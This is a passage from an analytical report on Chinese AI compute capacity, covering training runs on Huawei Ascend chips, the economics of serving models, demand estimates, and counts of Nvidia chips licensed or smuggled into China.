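There may be a larger Ascend site elsewhere in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the campus holds 123,000 H100e, all of it from 910Cs, and speculatively names ByteDance as the owner. The projected growth to 388,000 H100e in 2027 looks doubtful. The buildings may well be ready by then, but filling them would take about 335,000 more 910Cs, more than three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

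### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

The runs that developers have described so far are much smaller than the ones in the calculation:

| Model | Stage | Chips | Published details | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Full training | About 6,000 Ascends | 30.0% utilisation | Huawei's paper |
| Index SLM | Pre-training | 128 Ascend 910Bs | 2.8 trillion tokens in about 28 days | Developer's paper |
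| LongCat-2.0 | Pre-training | Over 50,000 Chinese accelerators | 1.6 trillion parameters, over 35 trillion tokens | Meituan's own account |
| DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model | Post-training | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | All parameters adjusted | Shenzhen government |

Huawei's papers show that its chips can train a large model from start to finish. Besides the mixture-of-experts model, *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a dense one on Ascends. Huawei has the most to gain from such results, and it had its own chip engineers at hand. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller job, but its developers used their own training software on Huawei's chips. They report that their runs on 128 chips recovered from failures within minutes, which would be harder with 100,000.

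LongCat-2.0 is the most important entry for judging scale. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model uses an average of about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) puts its training compute at about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about half of GPT-4's and a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

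Meituan didn't name the chip, but said that each one had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 GB, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham infers that the chip was the Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or something similar. He estimates that the run took about 33 days, assuming 30% utilisation and allowing for lost time. The model fits the hardware closely. It stores common word patterns in a large table so that the chips have less to calculate. Meituan also says that arranging the chips in groups with fast internal links raised training speed by about 30%.

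Meituan also says the run finished without going back to an earlier version of the model. That would be impressive on 50,000 chips, but nobody outside the company can verify it, and Meituan hasn't published the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate. Cunningham finds the account technically consistent, and I see no strong reason to doubt that the run happened. I'm less sure that it counts as a run on Chinese-made chips, because the 910Bs of that period could contain logic dies from TSMC.

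Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that Zhipu (now Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, was the only notable lab to name Ascend chips in its training documents. This establishes that Zhipu has used the chips, but not how large the runs were. Other labs may have used Ascend chips without disclosing it, since Hugging Face found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models.

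In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's model on 1,000 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all the model's parameters, which is harder than the common shortcut of adjusting a small fraction of them. But it started from a finished model, so DeepSeek had already done the pre-training. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) covers the same claim and notes that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but still struggle with training.

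### DeepSeek's attempts

The clearest reported failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. This account comes from press reports that Epoch AI repeats, and DeepSeek hasn't published its own. It concerns an older generation of chips and software, so it is weak evidence about the 950DT.

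Reports about the next model, V4, conflict partly because "training" can mean several things. DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascends. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training, but Huawei's statement didn't specify which stage. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* cites a SemiAnalysis finding that DeepSeek had designed part of V4 with Ascend inference in mind, but this doesn't establish which chips it used for training.

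In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham concludes that these could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but that there is no evidence V4's pre-training ran on them. DeepSeek is also unlikely to have pre-trained V4 on 950s, because Huawei was only starting mass production of the first version in the quarter before the preview.

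The claims about V5 are stronger. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, cited industry sources as saying that DeepSeek planned to train the model on Ascends. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the 950 as the model's core hardware. A Russian news item, *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), specifies that the plan covers pre-training, which would make V5 the first major DeepSeek model pre-trained on Ascends.

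Later in November, the Wall Street Journal's sources said that DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascends. They also said that DeepSeek had been limiting its chatbot since mid-November, for example by restricting the length of documents, to free computing power for training.

All of these reports rely on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has confirmed none of them. They are also hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's reported plan to use its 950DTs for running models, and with the supply of those chips, which brokers don't expect in volume until around the turn of the year. DeepSeek may have changed its plans once the new American rule on rented chips looked likely. Another possible explanation, which fits the chip supply better, is that it began with smaller test runs or with other Ascends and intends to do most of the pre-training in 2027.

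V5 could be a strong model even if it were far below the maximum size. DeepSeek trained V3, its main model of late 2024, in 2.788 million hours of H800 time, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. If an H800 counts as one H100e, the planned 160,000 950DTs could do the same amount of computation in about a day and a half at equal utilisation.

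Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a more current benchmark. Cunningham estimates that its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though he had to guess the amount of data. He calculates that 50,000 950DTs could complete a run of that size in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The 49-day estimate is consistent with 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation and a quarter of the time lost, so 8-bit training might take about half as long. About 27,000 chips could complete the same run in 90 days.

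DeepSeek could therefore train a model of K3's size on about a sixth of its planned cluster. Success would be good evidence that Huawei's chips and software can now complete a long pre-training run, which they reportedly failed to do with R2. It would not show whether 160,000 of the chips can work efficiently on one job, which a run close to Grok 4's size would require.

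## Judging whether Chinese-made chips can serve models at scale

Serving a model is less demanding on a cluster than training one. Each answer needs only a small group of chips, so 160,000 chips that can't work efficiently on one training run could still serve a model. If a chip failed, the developer would lose a few answers and could send those requests to another group. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* reports that China had to roll back demands that firms use domestic chips for training, but that Chinese chips have begun to compete seriously with Nvidia's in inference. Chinese suppliers now have 41% of the country's AI server market, though many of their chips contain foreign parts.

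### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Arithmetic speed mainly limits prefill, in which the model reads the prompt, and memory bandwidth mainly limits decode, in which it writes the answer. The two stages differ sharply in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Each token takes about 98 billion operations, at two operations per active parameter. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a book, takes about 10¹⁶ operations, which would take an Ascend 950 ten seconds at its peak 8-bit speed. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another.

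In decode, rereading the active parameters for every token sets an upper limit on the speed of a single answer:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

DeepSeek stores most of V4's specialised parts, the experts, as 4-bit numbers. The 49 billion active parameters would take up 49 GB if all of them had 8 bits and 24.5 GB if all had 4, so the true limit lies between the last two columns:

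| Chip | Bandwidth, TB/s | Tokens per second, 8-bit | Tokens per second, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | 33 | 65 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 68 | 137 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4.0 | 82 | 163 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8.0 | 163 | 327 |

No chip in the table can hold the model alone. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 800 GB, which requires six 950DTs with 144 GB each. Several chips can read their shares of the parameters at the same time, which raises the limit on how fast the model can generate one answer, though they lose some time exchanging results. DeepSeek's models can also draft a few tokens ahead and check them together, so reading the parameters once sometimes produces more than one token.

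The B300 has 6.75 times the 950DT's peak 4-bit arithmetic speed but only twice its memory bandwidth. Huawei's disadvantage per chip is therefore much smaller in decode than in prefill.

### Why Huawei split the Ascend 950

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) told customers that the 950PR would also suit recommendation systems and that the 950DT would also suit training.

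In a data centre that uses both, the 950PRs would process the prompt and send the stored intermediate results, called the KV cache, over the network to the 950DTs, which would generate the answer. The operator could then buy the two chips in the proportion its customers need. Xu expected agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to make prompts longer and prefill more demanding.

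The split also saves HBM, which would sit partly idle during every prefill if the two stages shared one type of chip. But the 950PR is a poor substitute when there aren't enough 950DTs, because it decodes at only about 40% of their speed. It may be even slower in practice, since Tom's Hardware cites a reported bandwidth of only 1.4 TB/s for a Huawei card built around the chip.

### Serving many users at once

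A 950DT generating a single answer at 82 tokens a second would use less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. Developers avoid this waste by batching, in which the chip reads a set of parameters once and applies it to many users' answers before reading the next set. Each user gets at most 82 tokens a second, but total output rises almost in proportion to the number of users until arithmetic becomes the limit.

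If a model used all its parameters for every token, Huawei's 950DT working in 8 bits would be limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth beyond about 125 simultaneous answers, and an H100 beyond about 295. The 950DT reaches that point sooner because it has more bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. Its faster memory makes up for its slower arithmetic in small batches, but in large ones it can produce only about half as many tokens as the H100.

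A mixture-of-experts model needs a far larger batch, because different users' tokens go to different experts and the chips end up reading most of the model. V4-Pro would need a batch of about 2,000 answers, spread over all the chips that share the model. Huawei's large networks should help here. According to Epoch AI, the messages between experts are very small, so how quickly chips can send and receive them matters more than the bandwidth of any one link.

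Batching also doesn't help with the KV cache, since every user has a separate one. In long conversations, these caches can take up much of the memory system's capacity and bandwidth, so bandwidth stays important even with many users.

### Bandwidth compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 would have as much memory bandwidth as about 0.3 million H100s, or 1.4% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's output. The same chips would have only about 0.5% of the arithmetic throughput. By 2028, the bandwidth figure rises to 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei is less far behind in bandwidth because memory has improved more slowly than logic, so a lead of three or four years gives Nvidia less of an advantage in memory.

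These percentages leave out the 950PR and every chip with foreign memory. Huawei's whole 2026 output would have the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, or 5% to 6% of Nvidia's total, based on Epoch AI's chip counts and the bandwidth of each type of chip. Without the foreign memory, the share would be about 3%, provided that the 950PR's memory is Chinese. Even 6% is a small share for a country that wants to serve its own population and customers abroad.

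The two chips are much closer in bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which gives both chips 0.2 GB/s per dollar. But the 950DT price is a guess. If the 60% price increase that Inc. Russia reported applied on top of that, a 950DT would cost $32,000 and the B300 would offer 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar. Neither calculation includes the cost of electricity or of the larger network that Huawei's systems need.

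Software could matter more than either price. In SemiAnalysis tests that Epoch AI cites, an Nvidia GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Each user received about 35 tokens a second in both cases, so the faster program served about 260 users per chip instead of 55. Huawei advertises 19.6 million tokens a second for an Atlas 950 SuperPoD, or about 2,400 per chip, but Xu didn't name the model or the speed each user would get, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the GB300 results.

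Nvidia's per-chip lead in memory bandwidth will also grow before it shrinks. Its Rubin generation has 22 TB/s, against 14.4 TB/s for the Ascend 970 that Huawei plans for late 2028. In Epoch AI's projection, Huawei's share of total bandwidth rises mainly because China makes much more HBM.

### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend chips

Huawei's chips can already run a leading Chinese model. Within hours of DeepSeek's V4 preview in April 2026, Huawei confirmed that its Ascend 950 clusters fully supported the model, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. The South China Morning Post reports that Huawei had adapted its entire line of Ascend SuperNodes (large multi-chip systems) for V4 inference.

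DeepSeek did some of this work itself, writing software that lets the chips calculate with one group of experts while the network moves data for the next. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, the software made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong alternative. Because the tests compared programs rather than chips, they don't show how fast V4 runs on Huawei's Ascend relative to an Nvidia chip. DeepSeek has open-sourced only the version for Nvidia's CUDA.

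Compatibility didn't solve the supply problem. DeepSeek warned at launch that V4 would have throughput problems until the second half of the year. It charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". Model size doesn't fully explain the price gap, since V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many parameters as V4-Flash and uses 3.8 times as many per token. Some of the remaining gap is probably meant to ration scarce chips. DeepSeek expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once Ascend 950 systems arrived.

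### Estimating demand from workloads

ChinaTalk tried to work out how many chips China needs by adding up what people and companies do with AI, from chatbots and business software to video generation and surveillance. The estimate has four steps:

1. All inference in China keeps about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. Business customers account for 50,000 of these, a figure based on OpenAI's disclosures about its own customers and a guess that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand.
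2. Inference chips are busy only 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. China therefore needs about 431,000 H100e for inference.
3. Training needs another 128,000. This starts from the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for V3, adds half again for likely underreporting, and scales up to the rest of the industry.
4. The total of about 558,000 H100e is a minimum. Assuming that only 20% of the whole national fleet is working at any moment gives 2.8 million.

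The result almost matches a colleague's count of chip supply, and the two analysts didn't share their numbers until both had finished. But the last step multiplies the total by five, which assumes a figure of 20% based on conversations and commonly proposed ranges. Using 10% would raise the result to 5.6 million, and using 30% would lower it to 1.9 million.

That step also seems to count some idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes idle chips. If training is spread over the whole year, only about 270,000 H100e are busy on average. Dividing that by 20% would give about 1.4 million, half the published estimate. The close match with the supply count may be partly luck, as ChinaTalk acknowledges.

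This method also can't reveal a shortage, because it estimates only the work that Chinese firms manage to do. It leaves out the customers they turn away and the products they never launch.

### Trillions of tokens a day

Official figures suggest that use is growing extremely fast:

| Date | Tokens a day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 trillion | Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* |
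| Start of 2025 | Over 1 trillion | Tang (2026), in *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | Tang |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) |
| June 2026 | Over 500 trillion | TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) |

The figures up to March come from China's National Data Administration, and Zhang found no independent data to verify them. TechNode took the June figure from another Chinese outlet. The reported figure more than tripled between March and June, which could reflect real growth or a change in what is counted.

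Estimating how many chips a given number of tokens requires is also hard. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the 21.1 quadrillion tokens that Xinhua reports for 2025 would have kept 3 million H100e busy all year, about 13 times ChinaTalk's figure for all inference. The assumed rate is probably too low, since each H100e handled about 10 million tokens an hour in the better of the two GB300 tests. Many tokens also belong to prompts that the system has already read and stored, so processing them again takes very little compute.

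Ordinary chatbot users account for almost none of the June total. About 602 million people in China had used generative AI by December 2025. If each used 1,000 tokens a day, ChinaTalk's figure for casual users, together they would use about 0.6 trillion tokens a day. Automated work probably makes up most of the rest. TechNode points to agents, which repeatedly retrieve information, reread their context, call other software and process the results.

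### Signs of rationing

The companies' own decisions are better evidence of a shortage than the token counts. Moonshot paused new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use after an update, according to Hindustan Times. DeepSeek has limited its chatbot since mid-November. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of capacity.

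The reported price increase for the 950DT would fit this pattern, though the evidence for higher prices is thin.

Rationing happens outside China too, since Anthropic has more demand than it can serve. Moonshot relies heavily on chips abroad, so its troubles aren't direct evidence about Chinese-made hardware. DeepSeek's case is more informative because it has access to Huawei's chips and software that runs on them. It still didn't have enough chips to both serve its users and train its next model, so it had to take capacity away from users.

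### Cheaper models and heavier use

One reply is that better models will make up for the missing chips. Fortune (2026) argues that the export controls may have helped Chinese developers by forcing them to become more efficient, which let them cut prices. Jensen Huang makes a similar argument about researchers with limited computing power, though his company would benefit from looser controls.

DeepSeek's recent models support the claim about efficiency. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much KV cache as the earlier V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a model it released in September, describes further savings. This model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. With 8-bit parameters, a 950DT could generate a single answer at up to 250 tokens a second, compared with 82 for V4-Pro,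 and reading a prompt would take about a sixth as much arithmetic as with V4-Pro.

The new model's main KV cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash's. A 950DT with 48 GB free could hold the caches of about 540 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, compared with about 135 for V4-Flash. DeepSeek reports that the underlying model matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. The finished model trails much larger ones on expert scientific tasks, as DeepSeek acknowledges, so users who need the best available model can't always switch to the smaller one.

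These savings increase what China can do with a fixed number of chips, but DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American developers can use them too.

Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for agents, whose growing contexts were straining its memory and networks. If the official counts are right, daily token use grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, which would cancel out a fourfold saving per token. Reinforcement learning adds to the load. DeepSeek says it gradually increased the number of tasks and attempts when training V4.1-Flash.

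The shift to agents helps Huawei in one way. Agents read much more than they write, and reading suits the 950PR, the chip Huawei can make in the largest numbers. But agents' long contexts also take up fast memory, which Huawei lacks.

Chinese-made chips could meet much of China's demand for ordinary chatbots. At the end of 2025, OpenAI served about 1,150 users per H100e. At that rate, the roughly 500,000 H100e that Huawei can make in 2026 without foreign memory would be enough for about 575 million people, close to the number in China who have used generative AI. This assumes that Huawei's software is as efficient as Nvidia's and that none of the chips are used for training. The estimate doesn't apply to agents, which use far more tokens. A company that uses a trillion tokens a year, as about 200 of OpenAI's customers do, uses the same number as 2.7 million people who each use 1,000 a day.

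## Counting the Nvidia chips bought legally or smuggled into China

TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators, so the ones in China are not evidence of what DUV lithography can do. But developers in China can train models on them even if SMIC makes few chips. Some were sold legally and others were smuggled in, and neither Nvidia nor the US or Chinese government has published a full count.

### Chips designed for the Chinese market

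After the October 2022 export controls, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links to other chips. The October 2023 rules ended those sales. Harithas counted 790,000 A800s and H800s combined. An A800 counts as about 0.32 H100e and an H800 as 1, so this stock could be from 250,000 to 790,000 H100e, depending on the mix.

Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China's legal imports and domestic production totaled roughly 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Nvidia's H20s made up about 220,000 of that and Huawei's Ascend 910Cs another 480,000, which leaves at most 500,000 for Nvidia's A800s and H800s and all other Chinese-made chips.

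Nvidia introduced the H20 in 2024 to comply with the tighter limits. Its arithmetic speed is less than a sixth of the H200's, so its H100e value is low and it is weak for training. It is good for generating answers because it has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, as much as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which works out at about 1.4 million chips, before the United States began requiring a licence in April 2025. Together they have the memory bandwidth of about 1.7 million H100s, more than that of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

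Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot*. Chinese firms can also legally buy two weaker chips, the L20 and L2, though a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP describes those sales as relatively limited.

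### The H200, from licence to delivery

In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. Chinese firms then ordered more than 2 million of the chips, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Each chip cost about $27,000. Business Standard reported in *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) that Nvidia planned to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February 2026 if Beijing agreed.

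According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the BIS rule of January 2026 attached several conditions to the sales. These include testing of the chips by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use.

Press reports of 750,000 to 900,000 chips refer to the number licensed for sale. In May, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that about ten Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 H200s, or 750,000 in all, but that Nvidia had not delivered any. Data that a House committee released in November put the total at 879,868 chips, including AMD's comparable MI325X, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). BIS turned down most of what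 the companies asked for. Alibaba, for example, asked for about 950,000 chips and received permission for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

A buyer also needs permission from Beijing. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese processors for inference. The House Select Committee cites earlier reports of more than 400,000. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

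By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese firms | Over 2 million | December 2025 |
| Requests for US licences | Over 3.4 million, including AMD's | By May 2026 |
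| US licences | 879,868, including AMD's | By May 2026 |
| Purchases Beijing would allow | Reportedly under 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | Reportedly 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Delivered to several large firms | About 10,000 each | By November 2026 |

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 H200s, which would have cost about $16 billion at $27,000 each. In the quarter to 25 October, the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and H20. That was about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, and the share in the previous quarter was less than 1%. Sales over the two quarters therefore came to less than $3.5 billion, enough for at most 130,000 H200s.

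The chips could not have been there long either, since Kessler said in July that very few had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia may have recorded some sales under other countries or not yet counted them as revenue. The figure of 600,000 may also be too high. In any case, the number that legally reached Chinese data centres was probably in the tens of thousands.

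On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The American licensing policy hasn't changed, and the Treasury secretary said three days later that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions. Nvidia could therefore resume shipments, and Beijing could still let in whatever chips are in Hong Kong.

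### What large H200 sales would have added

Chris McGuire, who wrote the CFR analysis of Huawei's roadmap in December 2025, estimated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, a third more than Epoch AI's later estimate, so his result doesn't depend on a low estimate of Huawei's production. If four companies shared the H200s equally and each put its 750,000 in one place, each would have a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

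The figure of three million was far too high. Washington licensed fewer than one million chips, and Beijing kept most of those out. If all the licensed chips had arrived, they would still have made a large difference. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 880,000 H200s would match the 880,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 production, including chips with foreign memory.

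McGuire also called China's refusal to import H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", meant to win access to better chips. China then gained access to a much better chip and still did not approve large imports. It may be holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but wanting to rely less on American technology now seems at least as good an explanation.

Chinese firms have meanwhile turned to a weaker product that needs no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. As with the H200 orders, these may not lead to deliveries.

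### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Jensen Huang denied for years that there was evidence of smuggling. In May 2025 he pointed out that one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack, according to NDTV Profit's *Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials*. The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026) cites Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat who attended the closed session, as saying that Huang acknowledged under oath on 1 December 2026 that some chips had gone to China. The number of chips is still disputed.

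Epoch AI's April 2026 study estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways, one based on chips that leave legitimate supply chains and the other on the market for those chips inside China. Both estimates include only chips that physically entered the country.

The first method starts with a list of alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases supply almost nine-tenths of the computing power:

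- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, though it claims that most of the front company's purchases went there.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that to the best of his knowledge it had not diverted chips to China.

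Epoch AI discounts the list for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have arrived, then scales the result up for undetected cases. If half of the alleged computing power reached China and investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be about 560,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method. A detection rate of 10% would raise the total to 1.4 million, and a rate of 80% would lower it to 180,000. The detection rate is the most influential number in the calculation, and Epoch AI chose its median of 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

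The second method multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit on volume per seller during the H20 ban of 2025. After adding chips for buyers who bypass these sellers, it gets a median estimate of 700,000 H100e.

| Method | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
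|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legitimate channels | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either method's own interval because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two. Averaging is reasonable if the methods make unrelated errors, but they share some cases, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The estimate also draws on earlier ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. ChinaTalk built on that work to reach 452,000 H100e through 2025, and Epoch AI used parts of it for its second method.

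The median estimate implies that smuggled chips provided about a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025. Of this smuggled computing power, about 480,000 H100e arrived in 2025 alone, nearly as much as Huawei can make in 2026 without foreign memory. If the lower bound is right, China acquired roughly four times as much computing power through legal imports and domestic production as through smuggling.

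### Gaps in the trade statistics

Customs records provide a check that doesn't rely on indictments or sellers. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, so these may be some of the same servers that appear in the press reports, and we can't add them to the 660,000.

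Part of the gap could come from differences in how countries record trade rather than from smuggling. Importing countries often record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where they send it. If a Malaysian factory sold a server to a dealer in another country who resold it to China, China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would not record an export to China. Epoch AI says only that the data are consistent with smuggling.

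In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis make the larger and less cautious claim that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 GW have ended up in China. They base this partly on private data. Their public evidence includes a gap in trade records, in which China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. As they explain, however, Taiwanese-made servers of any kind would create such a gap if they passed through a third country, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that are legal to sell to China.

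Nanos and colleagues make a better argument from price. Units shipped to China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, more than servers bound for the United States, and the price jumped in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these units probably contain AI chips. Some of those may be legal, because Chinese firms could also buy some AI hardware lawfully in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade is worth at least about $11 billion for the year.

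Based on the power figures for OpenAI's data centres, 1.5 GW would support 1 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 1.8 million if all were newer GB200s. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's median, but Epoch AI stopped counting at the end of 2025. Smugglers would have had to bring in another 340,000 H100e in 2026 to reach the lower figure, which would be fewer than Epoch AI estimates for 2025, and more than twice the 2025 estimate to reach the higher one. Without access to the private data, the lower end of SemiAnalysis's range is easier to believe.

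### What the chips are worth to a frontier developer

H100e figures understate how much useful work Nvidia's chips do relative to Huawei's. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C achieves about 60% of an H100's performance, although its peak speed is 79% as high. The H200 also has faster memory, at 4.8 TB/s, and runs Nvidia's mature software.

At the 30% utilisation assumed for Huawei's chips, 100,000 H200s could complete a training run of about 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly the size of Grok 4's training run and twice what the same number of 950DTs could do. A company with 10,000 H200s could repeat the pre-training of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about seven weeks. So even the small legal deliveries of 2026 were enough to train a strong Chinese model, though not one of current frontier size. If Beijing released 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong to a single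 developer, that developer could complete about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than the 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP projected for a frontier run in mid-2026.

Smuggled chips are harder to combine for one very large training run. The sellers that journalists found often had dozens of chips each. One said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. With 2,000 H100s, a company could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about two months, and smaller lots are useful for experiments and inference. But 660,000 H100 equivalents scattered among many owners are of little help for one very large run. The alleged Supermicro diversion suggests that smuggling can also happen on a larger scale, though the indictment leaves open who ended up with the chips.

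Some technical evidence suggests that leading Chinese developers have used restricted hardware. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns typical of Blackwell chips in the published parameters of Chinese models. It is impossible to tell from such patterns where the chips were, and renting them abroad was generally legal at the time.

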